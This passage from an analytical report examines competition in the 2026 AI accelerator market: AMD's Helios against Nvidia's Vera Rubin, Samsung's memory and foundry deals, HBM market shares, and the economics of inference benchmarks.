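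AMD can grow very quickly while Nvidia still dominates the market. TechInsights, a chip-analysis firm, predicted in *AMD Continues Advancement in the AI Datacenter Chip Market* that AMD would have a 13% share by 2030. The prediction probably dates from mid-2025, before AMD's largest accelerator orders. At the time, AMD's quarterly data-centre revenue had almost tripled in three years, from $1.3 billion to $3.7 billion, while Nvidia's had grown tenfold, from $3.75 billion to $39.1 billion.

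A 13% share of a $1.4 trillion market would bring in about $180 billion a year, more than three times AMD's revenue in 2026. That would be a gain by most standards, but the share would still be well below a third of the market.

The reasons for expecting Nvidia to stay ahead mostly concern its complete systems and existing customers, rather than the speed of a single chip. Creative Strategies' *AMD's AI Accelerator Business* makes this argument by comparing AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100, both now old products. The MI300X had more memory, which is useful for large models, but AMD's weaker software and networking held back the complete system, particularly in training. Nvidia's customers already had working tools and many machines, so they needed a strong reason to switch. Nvidia was also improving its memory, processors, networking and software all at once.

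Helios is AMD's answer to the point about complete systems, and TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* (2026) credits it with giving AMD a platform at that level. The point about speed holds up better. Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year, so AMD's own yearly schedule only stops the gap from widening. To close it, AMD has to improve by more than Nvidia does for several generations in a row. SiliconANGLE's *AMD calls its shot, but the real race is engineering velocity* (2026) therefore judges that AMD's engineering speed will be a better test than its July benchmark claims.

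Burke leads semiconductor research at Futurum, an advisory firm that has done business with the companies he covers. He thinks Nvidia's integrated design still sets the industry's pace. Nvidia grew with its own networking technologies, NVLink and InfiniBand, and can change them on its own. AMD relies on groups of companies that have to agree on a standard, which may take longer. AMD also lets customers such as Meta design parts of the network. Burke sees the value of that flexibility, but it leaves customers with decisions that Nvidia would have made for them.

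His other reservation is about the kind of demand AMD is meeting. Many large buyers want a second supplier to protect them from shortages and give them some bargaining power. Such a buyer might send AMD a steady part of its orders without ever considering it as the main supplier. In *AMD Q2 FY 2026*, he argues that ROCm has to mature before AMD can become more than a second supplier (Burke, 2026). Naji, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *3 reasons AMD's stock is falling*, expected investors to wait for clearer signs that Helios was winning market share.

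Morgan bases his near-term view on a comparison of AMD's results with his own year-by-year estimates of the market. He expects AMD to gain share in rack-scale systems in 2026 and 2027, but points out that any sales would raise its share, since it had none before Helios.

Nvidia's results make AMD's market forecast look attainable and show that Nvidia is collecting most of the money. Steady growth from $200 billion in 2025 to the level AMD forecasts would put the accelerator market at about $295 billion in 2026. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter was equivalent to $430 billion a year. Subtracting a fifth for networking and CPUs, the same arbitrary allowance as before, leaves $344 billion, which is more than AMD's forecast implies for all suppliers together. The comparison is inexact because the definitions may differ somewhat and sales late in a growing year are naturally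 above the year's average.

If that continues, Samsung can do very well as a memory supplier without any change in Nvidia's position.

### The case that the industry is building too much

The pessimists worry more about whether demand will last than about who wins. The memory business has long had this worry about demand. Memory chips from different makers are fairly interchangeable, so prices depend heavily on supply. High prices give every maker a reason to build new plants, but these take years to finish. Several can start production at about the same time, pushing prices down just when their owners need to recover the cost.

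According to Kim (2026), in *Samsung reports record profit as South Korean chip giants benefit*, Samsung and SK Hynix make about two-thirds of the world's memory chips and announced plans in June to invest a combined 800 trillion won in a new chipmaking hub in south-western South Korea. Samsung's share is presumably the 400 trillion won for Gwangju, so the two biggest suppliers would each be betting about that much on the same market, in the same region.

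Kim reported for the Associated Press that investors were worrying about this in late July, when shares in both companies fell despite record profits. Some analysts, whom Kim does not name, doubted that the spending would produce sufficient returns. Son In-joon, a semiconductor analyst at Eugene Securities, wrote that week that investors were turning their attention from short-term earnings to long-term sustainability, but did not go as far as predicting a glut.

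Chinese competition adds to the concern. The Chinese memory maker ChangXin Memory Technologies had just made a strong stock-market debut, which should help it pay for expansion. Kim also mentions reports that a state-owned Chinese company had begun mass-producing immersion lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers with deep-ultraviolet light. With a domestic supply of these machines, Chinese chipmakers could add capacity more easily. They would probably compete in ordinary memory before the most advanced HBM, but Samsung sells a lot of ordinary memory.

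Samsung, by contrast, expects a shortage. Kim Jaejune, an executive in its memory division, told analysts in July that the gap between supply and demand would widen further in 2027. He said demand was growing faster than Samsung could raise production, and that the company had signed long-term contracts with five large data-centre customers. Samsung plans to start building its second factory in Taylor before the end of 2026 and to have it running by 2030. Even if Kim is right about 2027, a shortage that year would be weak evidence of what the market will be like when the factory opens.

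In the short term, higher investment leaves AMD with less cash. In August, analysts collectively raised their estimates of its 2026 capital expenditure by 84% and cut their estimates of its free cash flow by 14%, according to S&P Global (2026). They raised their earnings estimates at the same time, so they evidently expected the spending to increase earnings rather than result in overbuilding.

The bigger risk to AMD is that its customers stop expanding. Morgan describes a scenario in which the industry builds data centres and too few people use them. He doesn't think this is happening, since demand still exceeds supply and component prices are rising. But he says the companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI systems are relying on token use to keep growing.

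The research group Exponential View, whose figures Su presented in July, estimates that monthly token use rose 158-fold in two years, to 35 quadrillion in February 2026. That is an average of more than twelvefold a year. Morgan guessed that the total would be "well into 50 quadrillion" by the end of July. If it was 55 quadrillion, growth had slowed to about threefold a year. That rate is based on a guess and covers only five months, but it shows how much growth could slow while the totals still looked impressive.

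Chips are also becoming more productive. AMD advertises up to 34 times as many tokens from an MI455X as from its predecessor, and customers who achieved even a small part of that gain could serve many more requests without buying more accelerators. AMD would answer that people use more tokens when they are cheaper, and that agents use far more than chatbots. That has been true so far, but the $1.4 trillion forecast depends on it remaining true until 2030.

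On AMD's November call, an analyst asked whether customers would have the financing and land for the roughly three gigawatts of AMD systems planned for 2027. According to Kovar, Su replied that AMD had good visibility into land, power and data centres. Her quoted answer didn't mention financing, which is the pessimists' main worry.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions.

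1. Is Samsung Nvidia's rival or its supplier? If most of its new capacity makes memory for Nvidia, Samsung's spending helps Nvidia stay ahead. It would help the challengers if the memory went to AMD and the designers of custom chips, or if Samsung's foundry won a large part of the work of making their processors.

2. Does the shift to inference weaken Nvidia's advantage? AMD is counting on customers who run finished models to care more about the cost of each token than about CUDA. People who back Nvidia expect its software and networking to matter in inference too.

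3. Can money buy more chips during the shortage? While parts are scarce, sales depend on who reserved them, and Nvidia has made very large commitments. If suppliers can expand quickly, AMD will find it easier to fill its orders, but a surplus could also arrive sooner.

4. Will the spending pay for itself? AMD could double its market share and still disappoint its shareholders if a price war took the profit. Samsung could sell everything its new plants make and still earn a poor return if memory prices fell before it had recovered what the plants cost.

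## Whether Samsung is Nvidia's rival or its supplier

Samsung does not sell a data-centre accelerator of its own. Whether it counts as Nvidia's rival depends on how much memory and chip manufacturing it sells to Nvidia compared with Nvidia's competitors, and on how many of this year's announcements have become orders.

### What Samsung and Nvidia sell each other

Samsung's main product for Nvidia is HBM4, but reports conflict on when Samsung began delivering it in volume. In March the market-research firm TrendForce described Samsung as an HBM4 supplier for Vera Rubin. In mid-July the Korean news site Dealsite reported that Nvidia had yet to place a volume order and had paid only for evaluation samples (Wang, 2026, *Samsung has yet to receive HBM4 volume-production order from Nvidia, Dealsite reports*). Two weeks later TrendForce wrote that Samsung was mass-producing HBM4 and had begun shipping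 it to customers including Nvidia.

Both July reports could be right if the first shipments were samples, or if Nvidia placed its order between the two reports. Nvidia had long-term memory contracts with Samsung by late August, though these may cover more than HBM. NVIDIA (2025) also listed graphics memory and several kinds of memory module as part of the partnership. Volume sales of HBM4 to Nvidia therefore probably began in the second half of 2026, some months after the March headlines.

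Samsung and SK Hynix aim to begin volume shipments of an eight-layer HBM4 stack to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026). Nvidia is reconsidering the memory for Rubin Ultra, its next accelerator. An eight-layer stack holds a third less data than a twelve-layer one but needs a third fewer memory dies, which is useful when dies are scarce.

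Samsung is reportedly willing to give work to a competitor to keep Nvidia's orders. Every HBM stack sits on a base die, a layer of logic circuits that passes data between the memory and the processor. Samsung normally makes its own base dies. According to *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies* (Shaik, 2026), it has agreed to Nvidia's request to use TSMC's 3-nanometre process instead for a custom version of HBM4E, the successor to HBM4.

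Samsung also makes the Groq LP30 processor for Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed this on 16 March in a conference speech, which appears in NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026). He thanked Samsung, said the chip was already in production, and expected it to ship around the third quarter. Nvidia had licensed the design from Groq, a chip start-up, and hired the team that worked on it.

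The LP30 does only inference and works alongside Nvidia's GPUs. It has 500 megabytes of very fast on-chip memory, while a Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM. Huang plans to have Rubin handle most of the work and the LP30 do part of the token generation. He suggested adding Groq chips to about a quarter of a data centre if many of its customers need fast answers. TSMC still makes the GPUs, so Samsung has a supporting role in Nvidia's system.

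Samsung's role as a supplier to Nvidia may grow. In June the two companies discussed whether Samsung would make a later Groq chip, the LP40, according to Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026). Samsung also planned to sell more chips of the LP30's type, made with its 4-nanometre process, in the second half of 2026, according to Branding in Asia's *Samsung Posts Record Profit for Second Quarter*.

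Samsung is also Nvidia's customer, so some of the money it spends on improving its chipmaking goes to Nvidia. In October 2025 the two companies announced plans for a computing system with more than 50,000 Nvidia GPUs to help run Samsung's chip factories. It will be used partly for computational lithography, which works out how to distort a circuit pattern in advance so that it prints correctly on the wafer. Nvidia says this improves performance twentyfold.

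### The companies Samsung competes with

Samsung's main competitor in memory is SK Hynix. The March shares, which TechSpot attributes to the research firm Counterpoint, were 57% for SK Hynix and 22% for Samsung, but these are now well out of date. The table shows Counterpoint's more recent estimates, as reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). SK Hynix's first-quarter share is 100% minus the other two shares.

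| Share of HBM revenue | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | about 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% |

Samsung's HBM revenue grew by at least 57% in one quarter, unless the whole market shrank. The older HBM3E still accounted for most of the industry's HBM revenue, and Samsung expected HBM4 to raise its share further in the second half. SK Hynix replied that rivals could not quickly match its yields, quality or customer trust.

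Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, has little reason to mind Samsung becoming a stronger second supplier. But it has strengthened its ties with SK Hynix. On 24 July Nvidia and SK Hynix's parent, SK Group, announced an AI initiative worth more than $500 billion that includes a long-term memory partnership, according to Reuters' *Samsung, Broadcom sign $200b AI chip deal* (2026).

Samsung competes with TSMC in contract manufacturing from a much weaker position. Its foundry had been losing billions of dollars a year when Huang announced the Groq order. Analysts told Reuters the business might turn around as early as 2027. Its other customers include Apple and Tesla, and Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in 2025.

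Eugene Securities analyst Son In-joon told a seminar in October that TSMC was struggling to take all the orders for its most advanced processes. He expects Samsung's foundry to make a profit in the last quarter of 2027, according to *AMD 리사 수, 삼성서 3시간16분…전영현과 'AI 동맹' 확대 논의* (권 and 황, 2026). If Samsung wins the orders that TSMC can't fill, it will take business from TSMC. Some of those orders will come from Nvidia's competitors, but Nvidia could place some too.

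### Samsung's deals with Nvidia's competitors

The memorandum that Samsung and AMD signed on 18 March covers HBM4 for the MI455X accelerator and DDR5 memory for Epyc processors and Helios, according to AMD's announcement. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-yong Meets AMD CEO Lisa Su at Seungjiwon... Non-Nvidia Alliance Emerges* presents the agreement as the start of a non-Nvidia bloc. However, Nvidia's Huang had thanked Samsung from the stage two days earlier.

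The memory part of the agreement continues an existing business, since Samsung already supplied HBM3E for AMD's previous accelerators, the MI350X and MI355X. The foundry part would be new, but in March the companies agreed only to explore it.

A foundry deal between Samsung and AMD had not visibly advanced by the autumn. Lisa Su spent more than three hours at Samsung's Seoul offices on 7 October, meeting Jun Young-hyun, the head of its chip division. When asked about foundry work afterwards, she spoke of a very broad partnership but gave no details of any contract. Han Jin-man, who runs the foundry, had been present when Su arrived for dinner in March but reportedly missed the October dinner. His absence is weak evidence, but if anything, it suggests that a manufacturing contract was not ready to sign.

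Even the optimistic forecasts don't include Samsung making AMD's Instinct accelerators, the chips that compete with Nvidia's. Eugene Securities suggests that Samsung could begin making gaming GPUs and laptop and server CPUs for AMD in the first half of 2028. The server CPU work would still help AMD in AI, because AI systems use those CPUs too.

Samsung has some leverage. Su was in Seoul to secure more HBM, and Samsung hoped to use that need to win foundry orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD seeks 'broader partnership' with Samsung*, which relays a Korean report. Su also met the head of SK Hynix that day, so AMD evidently did not plan to depend on Samsung alone.

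The agreement with Broadcom, which helps Google and other companies design custom chips, is potentially much bigger. On 25 July Samsung announced five years of expanded cooperation with Broadcom, running to 2030 and worth more than $200 billion. Kim (2026), in *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom*, called this a contract, but Reuters called it a memorandum of understanding "envisaged to exceed $200 billion". Nam (2026), in *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung*, still described it as a memorandum in mid-November.

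A memorandum of understanding normally records what two companies intend to do and leaves prices and quantities to later contracts. None of these reports mentions a minimum order or a penalty for buying less. Broadcom may already have placed firm orders for some products, but there is no public sign that it must spend any particular part of the $200 billion. That total would average $40 billion a year, more than twice the value of Tesla's entire contract, so the foundry would have to change a great deal to earn most of it.

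The total in the Broadcom announcement covers memory and packaging as well as chip manufacturing, and Samsung has not said how it divides. Reuters names only one product for Samsung's most advanced process, Broadcom's communications chips, which move data between machines. For accelerators, the announcement mentions memory and packaging. Broadcom could therefore buy a great deal of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung while TSMC continued to make the processors.

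Samsung's work for OpenAI is a clearer case of it manufacturing a competing processor. Samsung will make OpenAI a custom AI chip, probably for inference, according to *Samsung will make custom AI chips for OpenAI* (Shaik, 2026). Some in the industry hope for a similar order from Anthropic. Samsung bought a stake in Anthropic in a funding round that valued the company at $965 billion, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix acquire stakes in Anthropic* (The Star, 2026).

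Samsung has also invested in a company that wants to replace the GPU. Euclyd, a Dutch start-up founded in 2024, is developing processors and memory for inference. In September it raised more than €200 million, or $231 million according to International Business Times' *Samsung Is Betting On An Alternative To Nvidia* (2026). Samsung and three investment firms led the round, but Euclyd did not disclose how much Samsung contributed. An equal split among the four would put Samsung's share at about $58 million.

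Euclyd plans to deliver its first systems in 2028 and hopes to have thousands of business customers by 2030, but it has not yet proved the design in large-scale commercial use, according to 财联社's *三星，押注GPU替代方案赛道* (2026). Euclyd's founder, Bernardo Kastrup, said Samsung offered far more than money, including engineers and knowledge of the supply chain. The investment is small for Samsung, since the whole round, including other investors' money, equals about 0.4% of Samsung's 2026 budget for chip facilities.

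Such a stake commits neither Samsung nor the start-up to one side. Samsung earlier invested in the South Korean company Rebellions, which TrendForce's *Samsung Bets on Local Chip Firm Rebellions and Israeli Startup Teramount* describes as a homegrown rival to Nvidia. In August 2026 the head of Rebellions met Huang to discuss working together.

### What the customer list shows

In its half-year report, Samsung named its five largest customers as Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Hong Kong Techtronics and Supreme Electronics. Together they provided about a quarter of its revenue, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix 1H26 Chip Facility Investment Up 35%* (2026). Nvidia was not among them, and had not been before. Nvidia spent 17.6 trillion won at SK Hynix in the same six months, or 13.35% of SK Hynix's revenue.

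Nvidia could still be an important customer for Samsung, which is so large that a company can buy a great deal from it without reaching the top five. Samsung's revenue for the half was about 305 trillion won, so its five largest customers spent roughly 76 trillion, or an average of 15 trillion each. The fifth can't have spent more than that average, so Nvidia spent less than about 15 trillion won. Nvidia bought less from Samsung than from SK Hynix, but the list alone isn't enough to tell whether it bought slightly less or hardly anything.

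The list also shows which companies paid Samsung, and these may not be the companies whose processors use the memory. Supreme Electronics is a distributor, and Hong Kong Techtronics appears to be one too, so their purchases go on to other companies. Alphabet and Amazon buy ordinary memory and storage for servers, including servers that contain Nvidia GPUs. A computer maker might buy Samsung's memory modules for an Nvidia-based machine, and the sale would not count under Nvidia. If Broadcom buys the HBM for Google's accelerators, those sales don't count under Alphabet.

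Another limitation is that the list ends in June, before Samsung's HBM4 sales had grown much and before Nvidia expected to ship the LP30. The full-year list will be a better test.

Estimates of HBM shipments suggest that Samsung depends less on Nvidia than SK Hynix does. KB Securities expects 35% of Samsung's shipments to go to Nvidia in 2027 and the rest to Google, Amazon, AMD and others, Nam reports. Macquarie puts Nvidia's share of SK Hynix's shipments at about 65%.

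KB's analyst Kim Dong-won calls Google and AMD Samsung's largest HBM customers. If his 2027 forecast is right, Nvidia will take 35% of Samsung's HBM shipments. Google and AMD couldn't both stay ahead of it, because together they would need more than 70%. Nvidia would therefore be at least Samsung's second-largest HBM customer, which would be odd for the target of a rival alliance.

Kim Dong-won wrote just after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and he thought the resignation might mark a turn toward a more diverse industry. Nvidia reinstated Huang a week later, as NPR (2026) reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*. But the stronger part of Kim's argument was the growth of custom chips, which doesn't depend on who runs Nvidia.

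### Who gains from Samsung's spending

Samsung's new memory plants help both sides, because every maker of large accelerators needs HBM. Whether they favour Nvidia's rivals depends on how Samsung's customers compare with the market as a whole. TrendForce estimates that Nvidia accounts for 58% of the world's HBM demand in 2026, down from 66% in 2025. Other figures support this. SK Hynix had half the market in the second quarter, and JPMorgan expects it to provide 54% of Nvidia's HBM this year. If Macquarie's 65% is right as well, Nvidia's share of all HBM is

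0.50 × 0.65 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 60%.

By comparison, 35% is low, so an extra stack of HBM from Samsung is more likely than the average stack to be used with a processor from one of Nvidia's competitors. However, Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share of demand to be only 37.3% in 2027, with Google close behind at 36%. In that case, Samsung's mix of customers would resemble the market's. A fall of about 20 percentage points in one year seems too fast, so Samsung's memory spending probably favours Nvidia's rivals, though by less than a comparison with the 2026 figure implies.

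Nvidia also gains a little when Samsung supplies AMD or Google, which would otherwise have to bid against Nvidia for memory from SK Hynix and Micron. The gain is limited because each company has to test and approve a supplier's HBM before using it, and because Samsung's HBM helps AMD sell more accelerators.

The foundry spending appears to favour Nvidia's rivals more strongly, but for now the foundry probably does more for Nvidia than for AMD. Nvidia's LP30 is already in production, while much of the competitors' work is still planned or under discussion. Among the named customers, OpenAI and Broadcom have the most to gain in AI, and AMD may join them for other kinds of chips.

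Only the smaller investments help either Nvidia or its rivals but not both. Samsung's purchase of 50,000 GPUs helps Nvidia, while Samsung's stakes in Euclyd and Rebellions help companies that hope to take Nvidia's customers.

There is one thing over which Samsung and Nvidia are direct opponents, and that is the price of memory. Rising memory prices are squeezing Nvidia's profit margin and have strengthened the bargaining position of Samsung and SK Hynix, according to 이 (2026), in *엔비디아도 못 피한 원가 압박"···삼성·SK하이닉스, 가격 협상력 커졌다*. The fall that Nvidia expects in its gross margin, about 3.3 percentage points on revenue of $130 billion, comes to

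130 × 0.033 ≈ $4.3 billion,

which is more than AMD's entire operating income in its latest quarter. Memory prices won't account for all of it, and Samsung shares the gain with the other memory makers. Still, Samsung is probably costing Nvidia more as a supplier than through anything it has yet done for Nvidia's competitors. Building more plants should eventually weaken that hold.

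## Whether the shift to inference weakens Nvidia's advantage

Nvidia could lose sales if buyers care more about cheap tokens than about CUDA, and how much it could lose depends partly on how large the inference market has become.

AMD's Lisa Su estimates that inference made up half of spending on accelerators in 2025 and makes up 60% in 2026. Her estimate is hard to check because the same GPU can train a model one month and serve it the next, so a chip maker's shipment records don't show how its chips are used.

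Even if Su is right, training is still growing. AMD's forecast implies accelerator sales of about $295 billion in 2026, up from $200 billion in 2025. Spending on inference would then have risen from $100 billion to

295 × 0.60 ≈ $177 billion,

and spending on training from $100 billion to about $118 billion. Nvidia's sales suggest that the 2026 market is larger than $295 billion, in which case training has grown faster than that. So inference is adding a bigger market beside the one where CUDA helps Nvidia most, and Nvidia can keep all its training customers while it competes for the new business.

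### How a model answers a request

An accelerator first processes the prompt, the text that the user has sent. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the accelerator can work on all its tokens together. It uses each parameter it fetches from memory in thousands of multiplications, so the speed of its arithmetic usually determines how long this step takes.

A model writes its answer one token at a time because each token depends on the one before it. For each token, the accelerator has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, and it does only a couple of operations with each parameter, so its calculating units spend most of their time waiting for data. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data travel from memory to processor, therefore limits how fast the model can write. ServeTheHome calls it one of the major bottlenecks in AI inference.

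The accelerator also stores intermediate results for all the earlier text in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process that text again for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the conversation and uses memory and bandwidth that are also needed for the parameters.

For a single request, the fastest possible writing speed follows from how much data the accelerator must read:

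tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model that anyone can download, is for example a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters are divided into groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA стала лидером во всех тестах MLPerf Training 6.0* (2026). Operators often store parameters as 4-bit numbers, which take half a byte each, so the accelerator must read about 18.5 gigabytes to process those 37 billion parameters.

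AMD's MI455X has a memory bandwidth of 23.3 terabytes per second, and NVIDIA now lists 19.2 for its Rubin GPU. The limits are

23,300 ÷ 18.5 ≈ 1,260 tokens per second for the MI455X, and

19,200 ÷ 18.5 ≈ 1,040 for Rubin.

AMD's calculated 21% lead comes entirely from its higher memory bandwidth. Real speeds are lower on both chips because the calculation leaves out the key-value cache and assumes the memory always runs at its full rate.

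In the same example, processing the prompt uses far more of the chip's arithmetic capacity than writing the answer. Each parameter needs about two operations per token, so a prompt of 32,000 tokens requires roughly 2.4 quadrillion operations. At the MI455X's peak rate for 4-bit arithmetic, these take 59 milliseconds, while reading the entire model from memory once takes 14 milliseconds. Writing an answer of 8,000 tokens takes at least 6.3 seconds, during which the chip uses less than 0.3% of its peak arithmetic rate.

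The whole model occupies about 336 gigabytes, which fits in the MI455X's 432 gigabytes of memory but not in Rubin's 288, so a Rubin owner needs at least two GPUs to hold it. This is less of a disadvantage for Nvidia than it seems, because two GPUs also have twice the bandwidth, which raises the limit for one request to about 2,080 tokens per second if the link between them is fast enough. Operators of large models also spread them over many chips anyway.

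### Serving many requests at once

Serving one request at a time would not be commercially viable, so operators group requests into batches. The accelerator then uses each parameter it reads to serve many users before the next read.

With a mixture-of-experts model, different users' tokens need different experts, and a large batch ends up reading nearly all 336 gigabytes at every step. On an MI455X that takes 14.4 milliseconds, which allows about 69 steps a second. If the batch contains 1,024 requests, the limit is

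69 × 1,024 ≈ 71,000 tokens per second,

or 56 times the limit for a single request. Each user, however, now gets at most 69 tokens a second instead of 1,260.

In practice memory runs out first. After loading the model, the MI455X has 96 gigabytes left for key-value caches, or about 94 megabytes for each of the 1,024 users, which is enough only for short conversations. This limit is much of the reason for building racks. One copy of the model spread over 72 GPUs takes up about 1% of their combined memory and leaves nearly all the rest for conversations.

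The effect on cost is large. Suppose, for illustration, that an MI455X rents for $5 an hour. At 1,260 tokens a second, a million tokens would cost about $1.10. AMD has measured 21,333 tokens a second per GPU with large batches on DeepSeek-R1, a model of the same size and design as V3. At that rate, a million tokens would cost 6.5 cents.

An operator can therefore trade speed for cost, and any claim about cost per token depends on the speed at which the maker compared the chips. For example, in November NVIDIA (2026) published results for two of its systems serving agents with the model Kimi K3, both at an average of at least 50 tokens a second per user. The results came from MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark of AI services from the industry group MLCommons, which had yet to verify the result for one of the two, Vera Rubin.

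| Kimi K3, MLPerf Endpoints v1.0 | Vera Rubin | GB300 (previous generation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, all users | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second, average user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Power | 101 kW | 60 kW |

Vera Rubin produced about 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300. The gain came from running 32 requests per GPU, compared with one on the GB300, and individual users saw no improvement. At a slower speed per user, the GB300 could also have run larger batches, and the gap would probably have been smaller.

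### Why agents also need CPUs

An AI agent alternates between running a model and running ordinary software. The model might write code, which a CPU then runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can do little harm. The CPU returns the result to the model, and the agent may repeat this hundreds of times in one task. Each round uses CPU time that a chatbot's answer would not need.

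The conversation also gets longer with each round. In the MLPerf Endpoints sessions, the median input grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the three-hundredth. Agents therefore need more memory for key-value caches as well as more processors for their tools.

Morgan writes that the sudden demand for sandboxes left AMD short of CPUs in 2026, and that every CPU maker could sell all the CPUs it had. Su expected Epyc revenue to grow by more than 80% in the second half of the year. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* also describes CPUs as increasingly important to AI systems, though GPUs still do most of the calculation.

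Demand for CPUs to run AI agents' tools helps AMD more than it hurts Nvidia. AMD's Epyc processors can do this work alongside either company's GPUs, so selling them doesn't reduce Nvidia's accelerator sales. Nvidia also sells its own Vera CPUs, including in racks without GPUs. AMD estimates that its largest Epyc provides about twice as many cores as Vera in a 100-kilowatt rack, but it used the number of threads as a proxy for the number of agents and did not run any agents.

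### Helios and Vera Rubin NVL72

A Helios rack has 18 trays with four MI455X GPUs each, plus 18 Epyc CPUs from AMD's Venice generation. The Helios figures below come from AMD (2026), except those for the links between GPUs, which come from ServeTheHome. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.

| One rack | AMD Helios | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 MI455X | 72 Rubin |
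| CPUs | 18 Epyc | 36 Vera |
| HBM4 capacity | 31 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.7 PB/s | 1.4 PB/s |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic | 2.9 exaflops | 2.5 exaflops (3.6 with sparsity) |
| Links between GPUs, total | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s |

AMD's advantage in arithmetic depends on which Nvidia figure is used for comparison. Nvidia advertises 3.6 exaflops for inference, which assumes the chip can skip some multiplications by zero. AMD compared Helios with Nvidia's figure for ordinary, dense arithmetic. Real models vary in how much they benefit from skipping zeros, so neither comparison is obviously unfair.

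AMD's advantage in memory bandwidth is recent. Early descriptions of Rubin, such as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, give 22 terabytes per second for each GPU, but Nvidia has since lowered its specification to 19.2. AMD raised the MI455X's bandwidth by about 21% over its original plan. In July it claimed 6% more bandwidth than Nvidia, which fits the older Rubin figure. By November it claimed 20% more, according to ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026), although the MI455X had not changed.

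Nvidia's connection between CPU and GPU is faster than AMD's. StorageReview lists 1.8 terabytes per second between a Vera CPU and the two Rubin GPUs it serves, and 256 gigabytes per second for AMD's link. If the two Rubin GPUs split that bandwidth evenly, each gets about three and a half times as much as an MI455X. The difference could matter for agents. While an agent waits for a tool to finish, an operator can move its key-value cache to the CPU's cheaper memory and bring it back later, but a slow link makes that less attractive.

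In November AMD added a second GPU for Helios, the MI450X, which has the MI455X's processor and bandwidth but only 288 gigabytes of memory. Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, presents it as a cheaper choice for models that fit in that memory. The MI450X lacks the extra capacity that AMD advertises over Rubin, so AMD presumably expects some customers to decide that the extra memory is not worth its price. It has eight HBM4 stacks instead of twelve, so each must deliver about 2.9 terabytes per second, close to the highest rate at which Samsung has qualified its HBM4.

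### The claim of 30% more tokens per dollar

AMD's best-known claim for Helios is that it delivers up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's rack. The claim comes from *AAI 2026* (2026), AMD's press release for the July launch. According to a footnote in the release, AMD's engineers estimated the performance of both racks on the model Kimi K2 Thinking, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. They combined the results at low, medium and high speeds per user. For the cost, they used projected hourly rental prices for the GPUs.

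In July both halves of the ratio were estimates, because AMD compared its modelled speed for Helios with Nvidia's published figures, which were also modelled. The workload seems fair, since Nvidia uses the same model with the same lengths to advertise Vera Rubin.

The price is harder to assess. AMD doesn't say how much of the 30% comes from higher speed and how much from lower rent. If the two racks were equally fast, a 23% lower rent would produce the whole advantage. AMD's GPUs may well rent for less, probably in part because customers expect extra work with the software. In that case, the 30% would partly compensate for ROCm's weakness, and customers would have to spend some of the saving on engineers. Peddie notes that AMD publishes no price for any Instinct GPU, so outsiders can't redo the calculation with real prices.

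Nvidia could remove a lead that depends on price. To match it, the hourly rent for Nvidia's chips would have to fall by 23%. That rent also covers electricity, buildings and the cloud company's profit, so Nvidia would have to cut its own prices by more than 23% if it bore the whole reduction. Its profit margin is large enough to allow this.

In October, AMD engineers ran DeepSeek-R1 on the MI455X and measured the 21,333 tokens per second per GPU mentioned above. AMD describes this as up to 30% more than Nvidia's published result for Vera Rubin, which puts Nvidia's figure at about 16,400. This is better evidence than the July estimate because AMD ran a real chip, but the test did not cover price. The July estimate was also 30%, apparently by coincidence.

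AMD followed the rules of MLPerf Inference, the industry's main inference benchmark, but did not submit the result to MLCommons, whose members review each other's entries. It also used the benchmark's "offline" setting, in which all requests are available at the start and only total speed counts. This allows very large batches, which suit a chip with a lot of memory. Summarising documents overnight is a similar workload, but a chatbot or a coding agent has to answer quickly. Vera Rubin's results show how much test conditions matter. It processed roughly 16,400 tokens per second per GPU in the offline test, but about 1,300 in the Kimi K3 test, which used a different model and much longer prompts, with users waiting for answers.

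AMD's 30% lead in speed is larger than its lead in bandwidth or dense arithmetic. Larger batches could explain some of the difference, and so could timing. Nvidia's entry dates from the September round, when Vera Rubin was new and its software was presumably still largely untuned.

### What the benchmarks have measured

Helios has no result in MLPerf Inference 6.1, the latest round, which MLCommons published in September. Rißka reports in *MLPerf Inference v6.1* that Nvidia entered Vera Rubin as a preview, while AMD stayed with its older GPUs and put off the debut of the MI400 series. AMD may have had little choice, since Helios systems only began shipping through Supermicro in early November.

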